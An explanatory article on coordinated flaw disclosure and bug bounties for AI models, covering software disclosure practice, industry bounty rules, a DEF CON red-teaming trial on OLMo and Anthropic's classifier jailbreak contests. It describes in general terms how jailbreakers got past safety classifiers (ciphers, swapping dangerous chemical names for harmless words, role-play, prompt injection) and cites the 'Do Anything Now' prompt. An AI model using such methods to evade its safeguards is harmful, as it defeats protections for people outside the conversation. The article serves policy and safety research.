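# Coordinated flaw disclosure and bug bounties for general-purpose AI models

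## How software security handles reported flaws, and why AI models are harder

Coordinated flaw disclosure is a way of handling reports that an AI model misbehaves. Whoever finds the problem tells the developer privately, the two agree on time for a fix, and the details become public only after that. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) proposed the term in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, modelling the process on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which security researchers and software companies have developed over some thirty years.

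Companies offer general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, for almost any task that involves language. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a bomb. People keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways to word a request so that the model answers anyway. Jailbreaks are only one kind of flaw. A flaw is any condition or behaviour of an AI system that breaks a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, so a model that scores job applicants differently by surname has a flaw even if nobody tried to trick it.

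### One disclosure from start to finish

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University, passes reports between the people who find software vulnerabilities and the companies that must fix them. According to its *CERT Guide to CVD* (coordinated vulnerability disclosure), it has done this since its founding in 1988. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* defines a vulnerability as a condition or behaviour that allows someone to violate a security policy, whether or not the policy is written down.

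Up to five parties help handle a software flaw. The finder discovers it. The reporter, usually the same person, tells the vendor, which makes or maintains the product. The deployer, such as a hospital's IT department or a person with a phone, has to install the fix. An optional coordinator passes information among the others when they cannot manage it alone. One organisation can hold several of these roles, as a cloud company does when it both writes and runs its software. CERT/CC has held all five at various times.

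Suppose a researcher finds that the login page of a home router lets in anyone who types a very long password. She writes a report with enough detail for an engineer to reproduce the fault and sends it to the router company without telling anyone else. The company's engineers then validate the report by trying to reproduce the fault. Many reports fail at this point because they leave out a step or describe something the company already knows about. The company ranks the valid reports against each other, since its developers cannot deal with them all at once. This first sorting of reports by validity, ownership and urgency is usually called triage.

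Next the engineers write and test a patch. If the patch will take a while, they may offer a stopgap, such as advice to switch off remote login. The researcher checks that the fix works. All this time the report is under embargo, which means both sides have agreed not to make it public for a set period. When the embargo ends, the company and the researcher publish advisories that describe the vulnerability and tell owners what to install. A router stays vulnerable until its owner installs the patch, which is why CERT/CC counts deployment as a separate phase. CERT/CC adapted the sequence from ISO/IEC 30111, an international standard on handling vulnerabilities.

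Reported flaws are kept secret at first because a public warning without a remedy helps attackers more than owners. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor has a patch. It publishes sooner if attackers are already using the vulnerability, and later if the fix requires a change to a standard or to the core of an operating system. Vendors can negotiate, but CERT/CC does not agree to stay quiet until a fix exists, because in its experience finders who see no responsible route to publication often feel they have to publish on their own to force the vendor to act. Long embargoes also make leaks more likely, especially when many parties know about the flaw, and they give others more time to find it independently.

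In *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, CERT/CC says it may decline to help a researcher with a valid report because the report is too minor or the staff have no time.

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier is a number in a public catalogue that lets people confirm they are discussing the same vulnerability. A CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) score is a numerical rating of a vulnerability's severity. A disclosure programme is a published channel with rules for reporting flaws, and a bug bounty is a disclosure programme that pays for the reports it accepts. A safe harbor is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith within stated rules, and it can have the force of law. For example, HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map* lists a French statute of October 2016 that protects good-faith reporters who go only to the state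 cybersecurity agency.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found that vendors released patches faster once a vulnerability's details became public. They tracked how long vendors took to patch vulnerabilities recorded by CERT/CC and by SecurityFocus, a website that published them, and compared the rate of patching before and after disclosure. Disclosure raised the instantaneous probability of a patch, meaning the chance that a vendor that had not yet patched would do so at a given moment, by nearly two and a half times.

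That is a large effect, and it supports setting a publication date. However, vulnerabilities were not randomly assigned to early or late publication, so the comparison depends on how well the statistical model accounts for differences between the cases. The study also measured the speed of patches rather than harm to users, and publication informs attackers at the same time as it embarrasses the vendor.

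### One flaw in many vendors' products

The router example has one vendor, but many real cases have dozens, because companies build products from shared components or follow the same standard. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an association of the people who handle such cases, published advice on them in *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), saying that earlier guidance had mostly assumed one researcher and one company. A flaw can spread among what FIRST calls peer vendors, which implement the same technology independently, or between upstream and downstream vendors, where one supplies a component to the other.

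The KRACK attacks on Wi-Fi in 2017 are a well-documented case. When a device joins a protected network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on an encryption key. Radio messages can get lost, so the access point may resend the third one. The researcher Mathy Vanhoef found that an attacker within radio range could use this resending to make a device reinstall a key it was already using. That resets the counters the encryption depends on, which lets the attacker decrypt some of the traffic. The mistake was in the Wi-Fi standard itself, so even products that followed it correctly were probably vulnerable.

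Vanhoef wrote to the vendors whose products he had tested around 14 July 2017. Their replies persuaded him that the weakness was in the protocol and not a set of separate bugs, and he brought in CERT/CC, which sent a broad notice to vendors on 28 August. CERT/CC's public advisory, *Wi-Fi Protected Access (WPA) handshake traffic can be manipulated* (2017), came out on 16 October, about three months after Vanhoef's first messages. It included ten CVE identifiers, each for one form of the attack and not for one company's product, and listed the date on which each vendor had received notice. Apple, Google, Cisco and Intel were among the vendors notified on 28 August, while the chipmaker Espressif received notice on 22 September.

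Coordination on this scale did not go smoothly. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system, had known about the flaw since mid-July and released a fix on 30 August, more than six weeks before the public advisory. Vanhoef had agreed to this on condition that they kept quiet about what the patch was for, but he later judged it a bad decision because anyone who read the patch closely could have worked out how to attack systems that were still unpatched. FIRST's guidelines warn that one vendor's fix can reveal the same vulnerability in other vendors' products. LANCOM Systems, which makes network equipment, said that it learned of the flaw only on the day of publication and promised patches for that Friday. D-Link was notified on 28 August but was still waiting on 19 October for firmware from the makers of its chips.

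FIRST also lists reasons a finder might give up on the process and publish early. The vendor may have no contact address, may not answer, or may deny that the report describes a vulnerability. The finder may fear legal action, or may have more vendors to deal with than one person can handle, as Vanhoef did by late July. This last problem is the main argument for having a coordinator.

### What changes with an AI model

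The router's login page either accepts the long password or it does not, but a language model can refuse a request several times and then comply, and its makers expect it to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a spam filter. A report that the filter missed one email is almost useless, and even thousands of missed emails may call for only a routine update to the training data. A report that describes an easy, repeatable way to get past the filter is useful. So an outsider who wants the developer to act has to show a pattern, with enough attempts to make it statistically credible, whereas the router researcher needed only one demonstration. The exceptions are behaviours that a developer regards as unacceptable even once. Cattell and colleagues concede that deciding where a given case falls between these extremes takes individual judgement.

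Validation also requires both sides to examine the same version of the product. Router firmware has a version number, and a researcher can keep an old copy. Most consumer AI models run on the developer's own servers, users often cannot tell which version they are using, and developers continuously retrain many systems. Once the developer changes the model, outsiders cannot reproduce the original behaviour, so the finder has no proof if the company disputes the report. Ordinary web services have the same problem, and Cattell and colleagues note that CVE entries for them exist but are rare.

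A harder problem is that the developer may never have written down the rule that the model has broken. A buffer overflow, a coding error that lets an attacker write into memory the program should protect, is a fault in any program, but whether a chatbot's blunt answer about medication is a fault depends on what the developer meant the chatbot to do. Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's defined intent and scope, which works only if somebody has defined them. In their example, Facebook's rules for detecting hate speech and harassment are so intricate that an outsider can assemble a damning set of cases that reveals no real defect. The company can also reject a sound report by saying that the error rate is within limits, which outsiders cannot check. Reports of bias suffer from both problems, since the sample behind the report may be skewed.

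The definition of a flaw at the start of this section, from *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), is broader because it counts implied policies as well as stated ones. It is close to CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability, but it replaces "security policy" with policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. It therefore covers many problems that the CVE system was never meant to handle. Under the CVE programme's definition, a vulnerability must damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component, and a model that helps someone make a weapon may do none of these. In 2024 Cattell and colleagues could point to two CVE entries for machine learning systems, one of them a fairly conventional case of running hostile code. They also described a malware detector for which CERT/CC had published a notice but which never received a CVE identifier.

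Even when both sides agree that a jailbreak is real, the developer cannot patch it the way the router company patched the login page. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, attributes this to how machine learning works. A model learns from examples roughly which requests to refuse and which to answer. Better examples make it more accurate, but no model generalises perfectly from its training data, so it will always misjudge some inputs. Developers can make those inputs harder to find with further training and with safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that monitor a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous ones.

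Such defences can be effective. CNAS cites a January 2026 Anthropic result in which testers made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours and found some narrow jailbreaks, but none that worked across many kinds of request. Three months later, after attackers had gained a stronger method, the UK's AI Security Institute found a broad jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. These results come from different models and tests, so they do not measure a decline, but they show why a developer would hesitate to call any jailbreak fixed. Tighter defences also block some harmless requests, which a patch for a login page does not normally do.

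An embargo on a software flaw has a natural end point, when the vendor ships a patch and publishes an advisory urging people to install it. With a jailbreak, the developer may be able to say only that one prompt has stopped working, while a close variant still gets through. Publishing the method then carries some risk however long everyone waits. A fixed deadline still puts pressure on the developer, but it is unclear whether it has the effect that Arora and colleagues measured, because the vendors they studied had a patch to release and an AI developer often has only a better filter.

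Flaws in AI models are also harder to handle because companies offer a single model through many products. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Claude, which comes in several families and versions, with modes such as extended thinking. People use it on Anthropic's website, through a programming interface, or inside other companies' software, such as the code editor Cursor. Developers told the researchers that to fix a problem they need to know the model, the version, the means of access and the user's location, since local law may matter. Most of the reporting forms the researchers examined asked for the model's name, but either left the other details to free text or did not ask for them. In software terms, Cursor is a downstream vendor, and its position may resemble D-Link's when D-Link waited for its chipmakers.

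Some of these difficulties differ from those in software only in degree. Software vendors also change hosted services without notice and argue about what counts as a vulnerability. Software specifications can be incomplete too, and the Wi-Fi standard omitted the crucial rule that a key may be installed only once. AI models tend to present all the difficulties together, and software practice offers the least help with the lack of a true patch.

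### Flaw, hazard, vulnerability, incident

The differences between these four terms matter because reporting schemes use them to sort what they accept, and some accept only vulnerabilities or only incidents.

A swimming pool gate with a latch that does not catch can illustrate the difference between a flaw, a hazard, a vulnerability and an incident. The latch is a flaw because it breaks a policy, the safety rules for pools, and it would be one even if the pool were empty. Small children live next door, so the open gate is also a hazard, a set of conditions that may lead to harm without anyone intending it. A burglar who knows about the latch could use it to reach the back door, which makes it a vulnerability, a flaw that someone could exploit on purpose. An incident is an event in which harm, loss or a breach of policy has already occurred, such as a child falling into the pool or the burglar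 coming through the gate.

A flaw that makes a model overstate the safe dose of a painkiller is a hazard, a jailbreak is a vulnerability, and an actual overdose is an incident. Usage varies, however. Longpre and colleagues define "hazard" and "vulnerability" in almost the same words and separate them mainly by profession, with safety engineers using the first and security staff the second. Distinguishing them by intent is more useful, because a vulnerability involves an adversary who will look for a way around the fix.

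### Universal and transferable jailbreaks

Sources use "universal" to mean two different things. CNAS calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text gets a single model to give prohibited answers to many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields. Its example is "Do Anything Now", a prompt from ChatGPT's early days that users could attach to almost any forbidden question, whether about hacking, weapons or sexual content. A jailbreak that works for only one or a few prompts is non-universal.

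Longpre and colleagues use "universal flaws" differently from CNAS, to mean flaws that can affect many developers' systems at once. "Transferable" is the clearer word for a jailbreak that works on models from more than one developer, and it leaves "universal" free for CNAS's sense. The two properties are independent. A prompt might unlock everything on one company's model and fail on a rival's, or it might extract a single recipe from every model on the market.

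A jailbreak called "universal" may work on many kinds of request or on many companies' models, and the word alone doesn't show which is meant. The first affects how much damage the jailbreak could do through one model, and the second determines who needs a warning. Someone who finds a jailbreak that transfers between companies' models is in much the same position as Vanhoef in July 2017, with many companies to warn.

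## First bounties and first proposals for AI flaws, 2021 to 2024

Software bug bounties were routine long before any company paid outsiders to find flaws in an AI model's behaviour. The Algorithmic Justice League, a group that studies harm from AI systems, names the US Department of Defense and Starbucks among the hundreds of organisations with bug bounties. Twitter (now X) claimed to be the first to offer a bounty for finding bias in an algorithm.

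### Twitter pays for bias, 2021

Twitter cropped large photos in people's feeds around the point where a model predicted viewers would look first. In October 2020 users complained that the model chose white faces over Black ones, as The Next Web (2021) reported in *Twitter's image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic*. Twitter's own tests confirmed that the model treated people unequally. In May 2021 the company published the code and began showing ordinary photos uncropped.

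The contest ran from 30 July to 6 August 2021. In its call for entries, Twitter (2021) gave participants the model and the cropping code and asked them to assess for themselves the harm the model could do, using both numbers and argument. Anyone with a HackerOne account could enter. Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's machine learning ethics team, ran the contest with her colleague Jutta Williams, according to Tech Brew (2021), and a panel of four judges helped review the entries.

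Flaws in a cropping model are harder to test for than a security breach, where a team can ask whether an attacker got in. Kyra Yee and Irene Font Peradejordi of Twitter wrote afterwards in *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* that the scoring rubric was the hardest part of the work. The rubric had to be concrete enough to rank entries and loose enough to admit harms nobody at Twitter had thought of. They borrowed ideas from risk assessment in privacy and security and assigned different numbers of points to different kinds of harm. They paid particular attention to representational harms, in which a system demeans or overlooks a group of people. Judges graded both the code and the entrant's case for why the problem mattered.

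The winning entry used counterfactuals, altered versions of the same face, to show that the model favoured slimmer, younger, feminine and lighter-skinned faces. The runner-up confirmed the age bias by showing that the model rarely picked out people with white hair in group photos. Third place went to an analysis showing that the model favoured English over Arabic script in memes. The award for the most innovative entry went to one showing that the model favoured emojis with lighter skin, and the award for the most generalisable went to one showing that a plain border around an image was enough to stop the cropping.

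Several entrants found similar harms, which is some evidence that they were not artefacts of one person's method. Twitter concluded that the biases lay in the core model, which had probably learned them from public recordings of where people look in pictures. Other companies could have trained on the same recordings. Twitter had no list of those companies, so it published the findings and hoped they would use them.

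AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* praised the experiment but objected that Twitter had opened a minor cropping algorithm, which users could already test by posting pictures, rather than the one that orders people's feeds. Five winners shared $7,000. Twitter was already abandoning the model, so the entries did not commit it to fixing any system it planned to keep. The contest also created no permanent reporting channel. Twitter called it a one-off, ran it outside its information security organisation, and warned that it would close any bias report sent to its ordinary security bounty as "Not Applicable".

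### Chatbot makers leave the chatbot's answers out, 2023

On 11 April 2023 OpenAI (2023) announced a bounty on Bugcrowd, a platform similar to HackerOne, with rewards from $200 for a minor finding to $20,000 for an exceptional one. SC Media, a security trade publication, reported that 14 vulnerabilities earned rewards on the first day, with an average payout of $1,287.50.

Those rewards were for conventional security holes. The contents of prompts and answers were out of scope unless they had a verifiable effect on the security of an OpenAI service. The rules OpenAI posted on Bugcrowd explicitly exclude jailbreaks, along with getting the model to say bad things, explain how to do bad things, or write malicious code. OpenAI placed a warning in capitals above this list telling readers to stop and not skim, presumably because people kept submitting jailbreaks.

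OpenAI's reason was that model safety issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and that dealing with them often takes substantial research. It asked people to report these issues through a separate form so that its researchers could learn from the reports and improve the model. TechTarget quoted this passage in its coverage of the launch, so OpenAI was making this argument from the start.

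A developer has no true patch for a jailbreak, which is an argument against paying by the bug, but OpenAI's rules also gave people who reported model behaviour fewer assurances than those who reported vulnerabilities. For vulnerabilities, OpenAI promised a prompt first response, a timely remedy and public credit, and aimed to let the finder publish within 90 days. For model behaviour, it offered some legal protection through a safe harbor and said it might reward academic research in "very limited cases". Someone who reported a jailbreak through the form was promised no reply and given no date after which publishing would be acceptable.

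Google (2023) published its own bounty criteria on 26 October 2023. The criteria depended mostly on who was harmed. Google would pay for certain prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email, that a model reads while working for somebody else. The injection had to change the victim's account without the victim noticing, or contribute to decisions that affected the victim. Google would also pay for attacks that extracted sensitive private data from a model's training set, or the exact weights of a confidential model. It would not pay a user who got the product to produce forbidden or false content in the user's own session, and it directed complaints about content to an existing channel.

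Google also excludes harm that other tools already make possible, such as answering a harmful question when the answer is available online. Under this rule, a jailbreak that only produced public information would have earned no bounty even if Google had accepted jailbreaks.

Microsoft opened its programme on 12 October 2023, offering up to $15,000 for vulnerabilities in Bing's chatbot and image generator (Miyashita, 2023, *Introducing the Microsoft AI Bug Bounty Program featuring the AI-powered Bing experience*). ITPro's *New Bing AI bug bounty program offers rewards of up to $15,000* listed bypassing the chatbot's restrictions on behaviour or session length among the findings that could earn money. On paper, Microsoft came closer to paying for a jailbreak than its competitors did. The rules in place by November 2024 offer up to $30,000, but they exclude offensive or inaccurate answers and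 any injected prompt whose results only the attacker sees.

Counting only harm to another user makes sense for stolen accounts but works badly when someone gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison, because the people at risk are neither in the session nor customers of the company. The three companies' rules at most sent reports of such cases to a feedback form.

Google still excluded jailbreaks when it relaunched its AI bounty in 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, the company's reason was that a reward programme is the wrong format for content problems. By then Google had paid over $430,000 for AI reports, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*, which takes the figure from Security Week. Google paid nearly $12 million across all its bounties in 2024.

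### A disclosure process designed for AI

Before chatbots became popular, staff at CERT/CC asked whether existing vulnerability management practices could handle machine learning. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2021) ran a thought experiment in which flaws in such systems received CVE identifiers. They could answer some of the resulting questions but thought others would require a new paradigm of vulnerability management, new automated reasoning systems, or both. A Stanford working paper, *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, more confidently recommended applying established policies to AI, because too many organisations were adopting systems without knowing their weaknesses. It covered deliberate attacks, where security practice fits best, rather than bias or ordinary error.

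A paper by Cattell and colleagues, first circulated in February 2024 as *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, proposed keeping the sequence of private report, review and publication but changing the test for what counts as a flaw. Reviewers would judge each model against a document about that model, whereas the CVE system applies one definition of a vulnerability to every product.

That document is an extended model card. Developers already publish model cards to describe a model's purpose and limitations. Cattell and colleagues want the card to cover the complete system, including any filters around the model, and to separate intent from scope. Intent consists of a mission statement and as many precise measures as the developer can give. In one of their examples, the maker of a malware detector gives error rates that a customer could check. For any customer with more than 100 devices, the maker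 states, the detector wrongly flags one harmless file in a thousand and misses one malicious file in ten. Scope lists the known problems that the developer cannot or will not fix within a year, such as prompt injection in a model released without protections.

The card lets people outside a company tell which rule a model has broken. It also allows the same behaviour to be a flaw in one model and not in another. Cattell and colleagues contrast Meta's Llama 2, which came with a detailed card, with a model from the French company Mistral that was meant for others to adapt and build into their own systems. Mistral's card was too sparse to support a process like theirs. The example shows the idea's main weakness. Developers write the standard for their own models, so if a developer promises very little, it is very hard to show that its model is flawed.

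A fixed card is not enough for general-purpose models, because people use them for things the developer never described. Cattell and colleagues therefore add a "common use" clause. When a use passes a threshold, such as a certain share of users, the developer would add it to the card at a quarterly or half-yearly review, and outsiders could then report flaws in that use. They do not specify the threshold. In most cases only the developer would have the usage figures, so the clause depends on the good faith of the company it is meant to hold to account. Cattell and colleagues hope that an industry-wide body will eventually keep a numbered catalogue of common uses.

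An independent panel would adjudicate when a developer rejects a sound report, for instance on statistical grounds that the reporter cannot check. Under the proposal, the developer first confirms that the examples match the claim, then decides whether the behaviour is in scope and breaks the stated intent. A reporter whose report is rejected at any point can appeal. The panel may ask for the developer's confidential data and need not show it to the reporter. If the data does not refute the report, the panel recognises the flaw. It could also recommend publicising a problem that lies outside the card but affects a common use.

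Software has similar arrangements. MITRE, the non-profit that manages the CVE catalogue, settles disputes over entries, and both Bugcrowd and HackerOne have ways to contest a decision. Cattell and colleagues expect few appeals, and suggest that the outside auditors policymakers were already discussing could hear them. They do not explain what would happen if a developer refused to hand over its data or ignored a ruling. Joining is voluntary, and they assume developers will want to join because early warning is in their interest.

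The remaining part, automated verification, addresses the problem that models change from day to day. Each report would include the inputs and the outputs the model should not have given, in a format that a program can run again. The program could then confirm the behaviour before the developer's next update removed the evidence. The developer would add these examples to its own tests and repeat them at intervals, since a flaw that disappears from one version may come back in the next. Automated verification would also save staff a good deal of sorting. It is easy for a misclassified file, but for a chatbot, a person or a program still has to decide whether a new answer is as bad as the old one.

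Accepted reports would go into a catalogue called Common Flaws and Exposures, modelled on CVE. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge obstacles, including the lack of any standard for model cards. They also note that the same weakness can matter in one application and be harmless in another.

### The OLMo trial at DEF CON, August 2024

CERT/CC also returned to the subject in 2024 with *Lessons Learned in Coordinated Disclosure for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems*, a white paper by Allen Householder and eight co-authors. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) cites it and the Cattell proposal among works on disclosure protocols designed specifically for AI, and describes an attempt to run such a protocol.

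AI Village, a volunteer group that organises AI events at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas, held Generative Red Team 2 there over two days from 9 August 2024. It had said beforehand that existing AI bounties excluded the most difficult harms. Its contest the year before had rewarded single examples of bad behaviour, but this time it told prospective entrants in *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* that it wanted proper evaluations. Anthropic opened a bounty for jailbreaks the same month.

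The target was OLMo, an openly published language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). A separate Ai2 model, WildGuard, screened requests to OLMo and its answers for harmful content. Staff from Ai2 and from the UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation that works with Ai2 on OLMo, formed a vendor panel that ruled on reports as a company would. Other volunteers acted as ombudspeople and took the participants' side in discussions.

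The organisers took their definition of a flaw from the Cattell proposal. In practice, participants had to show that OLMo violated its model card. The organisers had written a new card that combined test results with statements of intent, and they deliberately overstated its claims. The card described OLMo as suitable for all common uses of a language model and WildGuard as a barrier against harmful ones.

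The panel considered whether the problem in each report was significant, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the documentation. AI Village told participants that a hurried judge might reply with a CVSS-style code such as "C:U/S:V/E:A", meaning consistency unknown, significance violation, evidence adequate. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the standard of proof was higher than in the previous year because participants had to prove that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs.

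The 495 participants prepared 200 reports, and the panel paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. The panel checked each report quickly first and fully reviewed only those that passed. It sent most submissions back at the first stage, most often because the participant had shown only one instance of a known failure, such as a single prompt that got past the filter. One instance would have been enough for ordinary software, but the panel wanted evidence of a pattern.

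Many participants were used to proving a point with one working attack, so the panel changed its awards to keep them interested. After half a day of judging, according to AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*, it raised the award for a flaw that required a change to the model card tenfold, to $500, and added a $50 award for a single prompt that broke the card. Participants could produce jailbreaks easily and submitted so many that the panel stopped paying $50 for them at the end of the first day.

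McGregor and colleagues follow one participant, a security engineer, through these changes. He first submitted single jailbreaks and was frustrated when the panel rejected them. The $50 awards encouraged him, and he was annoyed again when they ended. After several conversations with the panel, he learned to build a systematic case and won two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. He earned $2,350 in total, nearly a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the small early payments, and they recommend that developers keep some limited reward for single examples.

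A policy researcher asked OLMo for legal advice because the model card's broad claims could be read as supporting that use. The model readily gave advice, with some errors and made-up details. The panel accepted the report and changed the card to rule out legal advice.

### What went wrong

The organisers were responsible for the most serious fault. While working through reports, the panel discovered that WildGuard was running with a more permissive setting than expected. When WildGuard flagged a harmful request, the system passed it back to OLMo with added instructions to refuse, instead of issuing a fixed refusal, and OLMo did not always refuse. This made jailbreaks easier. Since the vast majority of submissions concerned the filter, many were partly reports about an undocumented configuration that participants could not see. McGregor and colleagues conclude that documentation has to describe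 the performance of the whole system, as the Cattell proposal had already recommended.

The organisers had three months to plan the event and joined together four existing pieces of software. The system's one real strength was that it logged every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide the successes and report only the failures. Spot checks still found reports whose arguments did not match their data. Participants could not label answers as safe or unsafe and had to describe their judgements in free text. The organisers' automated scoring caused more confusion than it removed, which is a warning for anyone who hopes to verify reports about chatbots by machine. The event kept going because help desk staff explained to participants, one at a time, what a good report looked like, which would be hard to do in an online programme open to the world.

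The panel also had trouble deciding what was harmful. The danger of a request can depend on who makes it, and some material that is illegal in one country is celebrated in another. Legal experts were available, and panelists looked up whether a given chemical formula was dangerous. McGregor and colleagues suspect that the panel managed partly because the hackers had similar backgrounds and submitted similar reports. They advise developers that cannot judge reports about some use of their model to prohibit that use and train the model to refuse it.

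### The model card as a yardstick

The legal advice case is the best evidence that people can judge a flaw against a model's documentation. A participant produced behaviour that contradicted a claim in the model card, and the panel could agree without settling what the ideal chatbot would do. The security engineer's progress also suggests that people trained to find individual vulnerabilities can learn to write statistical reports within two days.

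Even in the legal advice case, the researcher had found a gap between two documents at least as much as a defect in the model, because Ai2 had already disclaimed legal advice in other documentation that the participants had not received. The remedy was a sentence in the model card, which did not change how readily OLMo gave legal advice. McGregor and colleagues argue that the new wording makes harm much less likely among responsible users, and they mention two incidents in which lawyers relying on ChatGPT and Google's Bard submitted court papers with invented cases. It is unclear how many people in those lawyers' position would have read a model card, and the trial had no way to measure it.

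Developers disagree about whether to pay for reports that lead to documentation changes. The OLMo panel paid $500 for a report that showed where the model card had to change, whereas Microsoft's November 2024 rules exclude vulnerabilities that the company resolves only by updating documentation. Microsoft's position makes some sense, because a developer that can resolve a flaw by disclaiming it can easily avoid fixing it. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge this problem and discuss an alternative, in which developers list only the uses they have shown to be safe and treat all others as unsupported. Few companies that sell a general-purpose model would welcome a short list of supported uses, and McGregor and colleagues think a mixture of the two approaches is probably best.

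The card gave much less guidance on jailbreaks, which most participants were interested in. According to the card, WildGuard would stop harmful uses, but the panel still had to decide case by case what was harmful and how many failures made a pattern. One reference was HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests that Ai2 used as evidence that the model refused them, but a benchmark score does not show whether a new kind of request belongs in the same category. The panel also changed its standards for jailbreaks during the event, which was sensible for a first attempt but meant that the same report could have earned $50 on Friday and nothing on Saturday.

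No second panel judged the same reports, so nobody knows whether another group would have reached the same decisions. The people who ran the vendor panel also helped write up the trial. The announcement had promised that independent experts would help settle disputes, but the help that McGregor and colleagues describe came from the ombudspeople, who talked participants through their problems and moved reports towards acceptance. The vendor panel made the final decisions. The trial therefore left the adjudication panel in the Cattell proposal largely untested, including its hardest task, overruling a company that has money at stake and data it does not want to show.

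The trial could not test an embargo either, because Ai2 is unusually open, the judging took place in a public hall, and the organisers had promised to release all the data shortly afterwards. McGregor and colleagues do not settle what a developer should disclose, how soon, or which flaws it has a duty to fix.

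## Bounties for jailbreaks and safety failures, 2024 to 2026

In August 2024, Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 to break a safeguard it had not yet released. This was a safety bounty, which pays for finding harmful model behaviour rather than conventional security holes. Microsoft's 2023 bounty had covered some ways around Bing's restrictions, and Anthropic already ran an invitation-only scheme for safety problems in its released models. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) therefore overstated slightly in reporting that no technology company then had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers.

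### Anthropic pays for universal jailbreaks

According to Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, a jailbreak would count as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. The company was most worried about cybersecurity and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Applicants to the program needed experience in AI security or a record of finding jailbreaks, and they had about a week to apply. Others could report safety problems by email.

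The safeguard was a pair of classifiers, one checking the user's questions and the other checking the model's answers. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), staff write a list of principles that separates allowed content, such as a recipe for mustard, from forbidden content, such as a recipe for mustard gas. Claude then helps generate many example questions and answers of both kinds. The team translates these into other languages, rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and trains the classifiers on the result.

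Participants in the first round attacked a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They received ten forbidden questions and had to find one jailbreak that produced detailed answers to all ten. Anthropic counted 183 people as active, meaning they had sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Anthropic estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours over two months, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions and used a lot of computing power, so Anthropic did not think it practical to deploy. The company's summary does not mention payments for partial results.

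Anthropic then built a version that needed less compute and opened it to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. The demo had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Two days in, the company offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. Nearly 14,000 people tried the demo, and the 339 who passed at least one level spent about 3,700 hours on it in total.

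Four participants cleared all eight levels, all on the sixth or seventh day. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. It called a second participant's jailbreak borderline because the participant had fed in parts of the answer to the last question and reworked the prompt for some of the other questions. The other two used methods that did not meet the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000, which was $25,000 more than it had promised.

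Participants succeeded by using ciphers to get text past the classifier that reads answers, replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words such as "water", setting up role-play scenarios, and using prompt injection.

The numbers from the two rounds are too small to show that the successor was weaker than the prototype. If the true rate were one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours of effort, a 3,000-hour contest would still find none about 44% of the time, assuming all hours are equally skilled. The tasks also differed. In the demo, participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas somebody trying to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week, when in normal service it could have updated them and investigated users who repeatedly triggered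 them. These are fair reasons to think the demo was easier than a real attack, but a real attacker has more than seven days and no reason to tell Anthropic about a success.

The $55,000 in bounties that Anthropic paid for the demo works out to about $15 for each hour spent by the 339 participants who passed at least one level, and $5.50 or less an hour if everyone who tried is included.

The next round opened in May 2025 with a maximum bounty of $25,000. According to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), the round began with participants from 2024 and admitted new applicants by invitation. They attacked an updated, unreleased classifier system on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic was preparing its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which its policy requires for models that could give serious help with CBRN weapons. The round ended on 18 May, and four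 days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new programme covering Claude Opus 4. The company's update did not report how many people had taken part or whether any had won a bounty.

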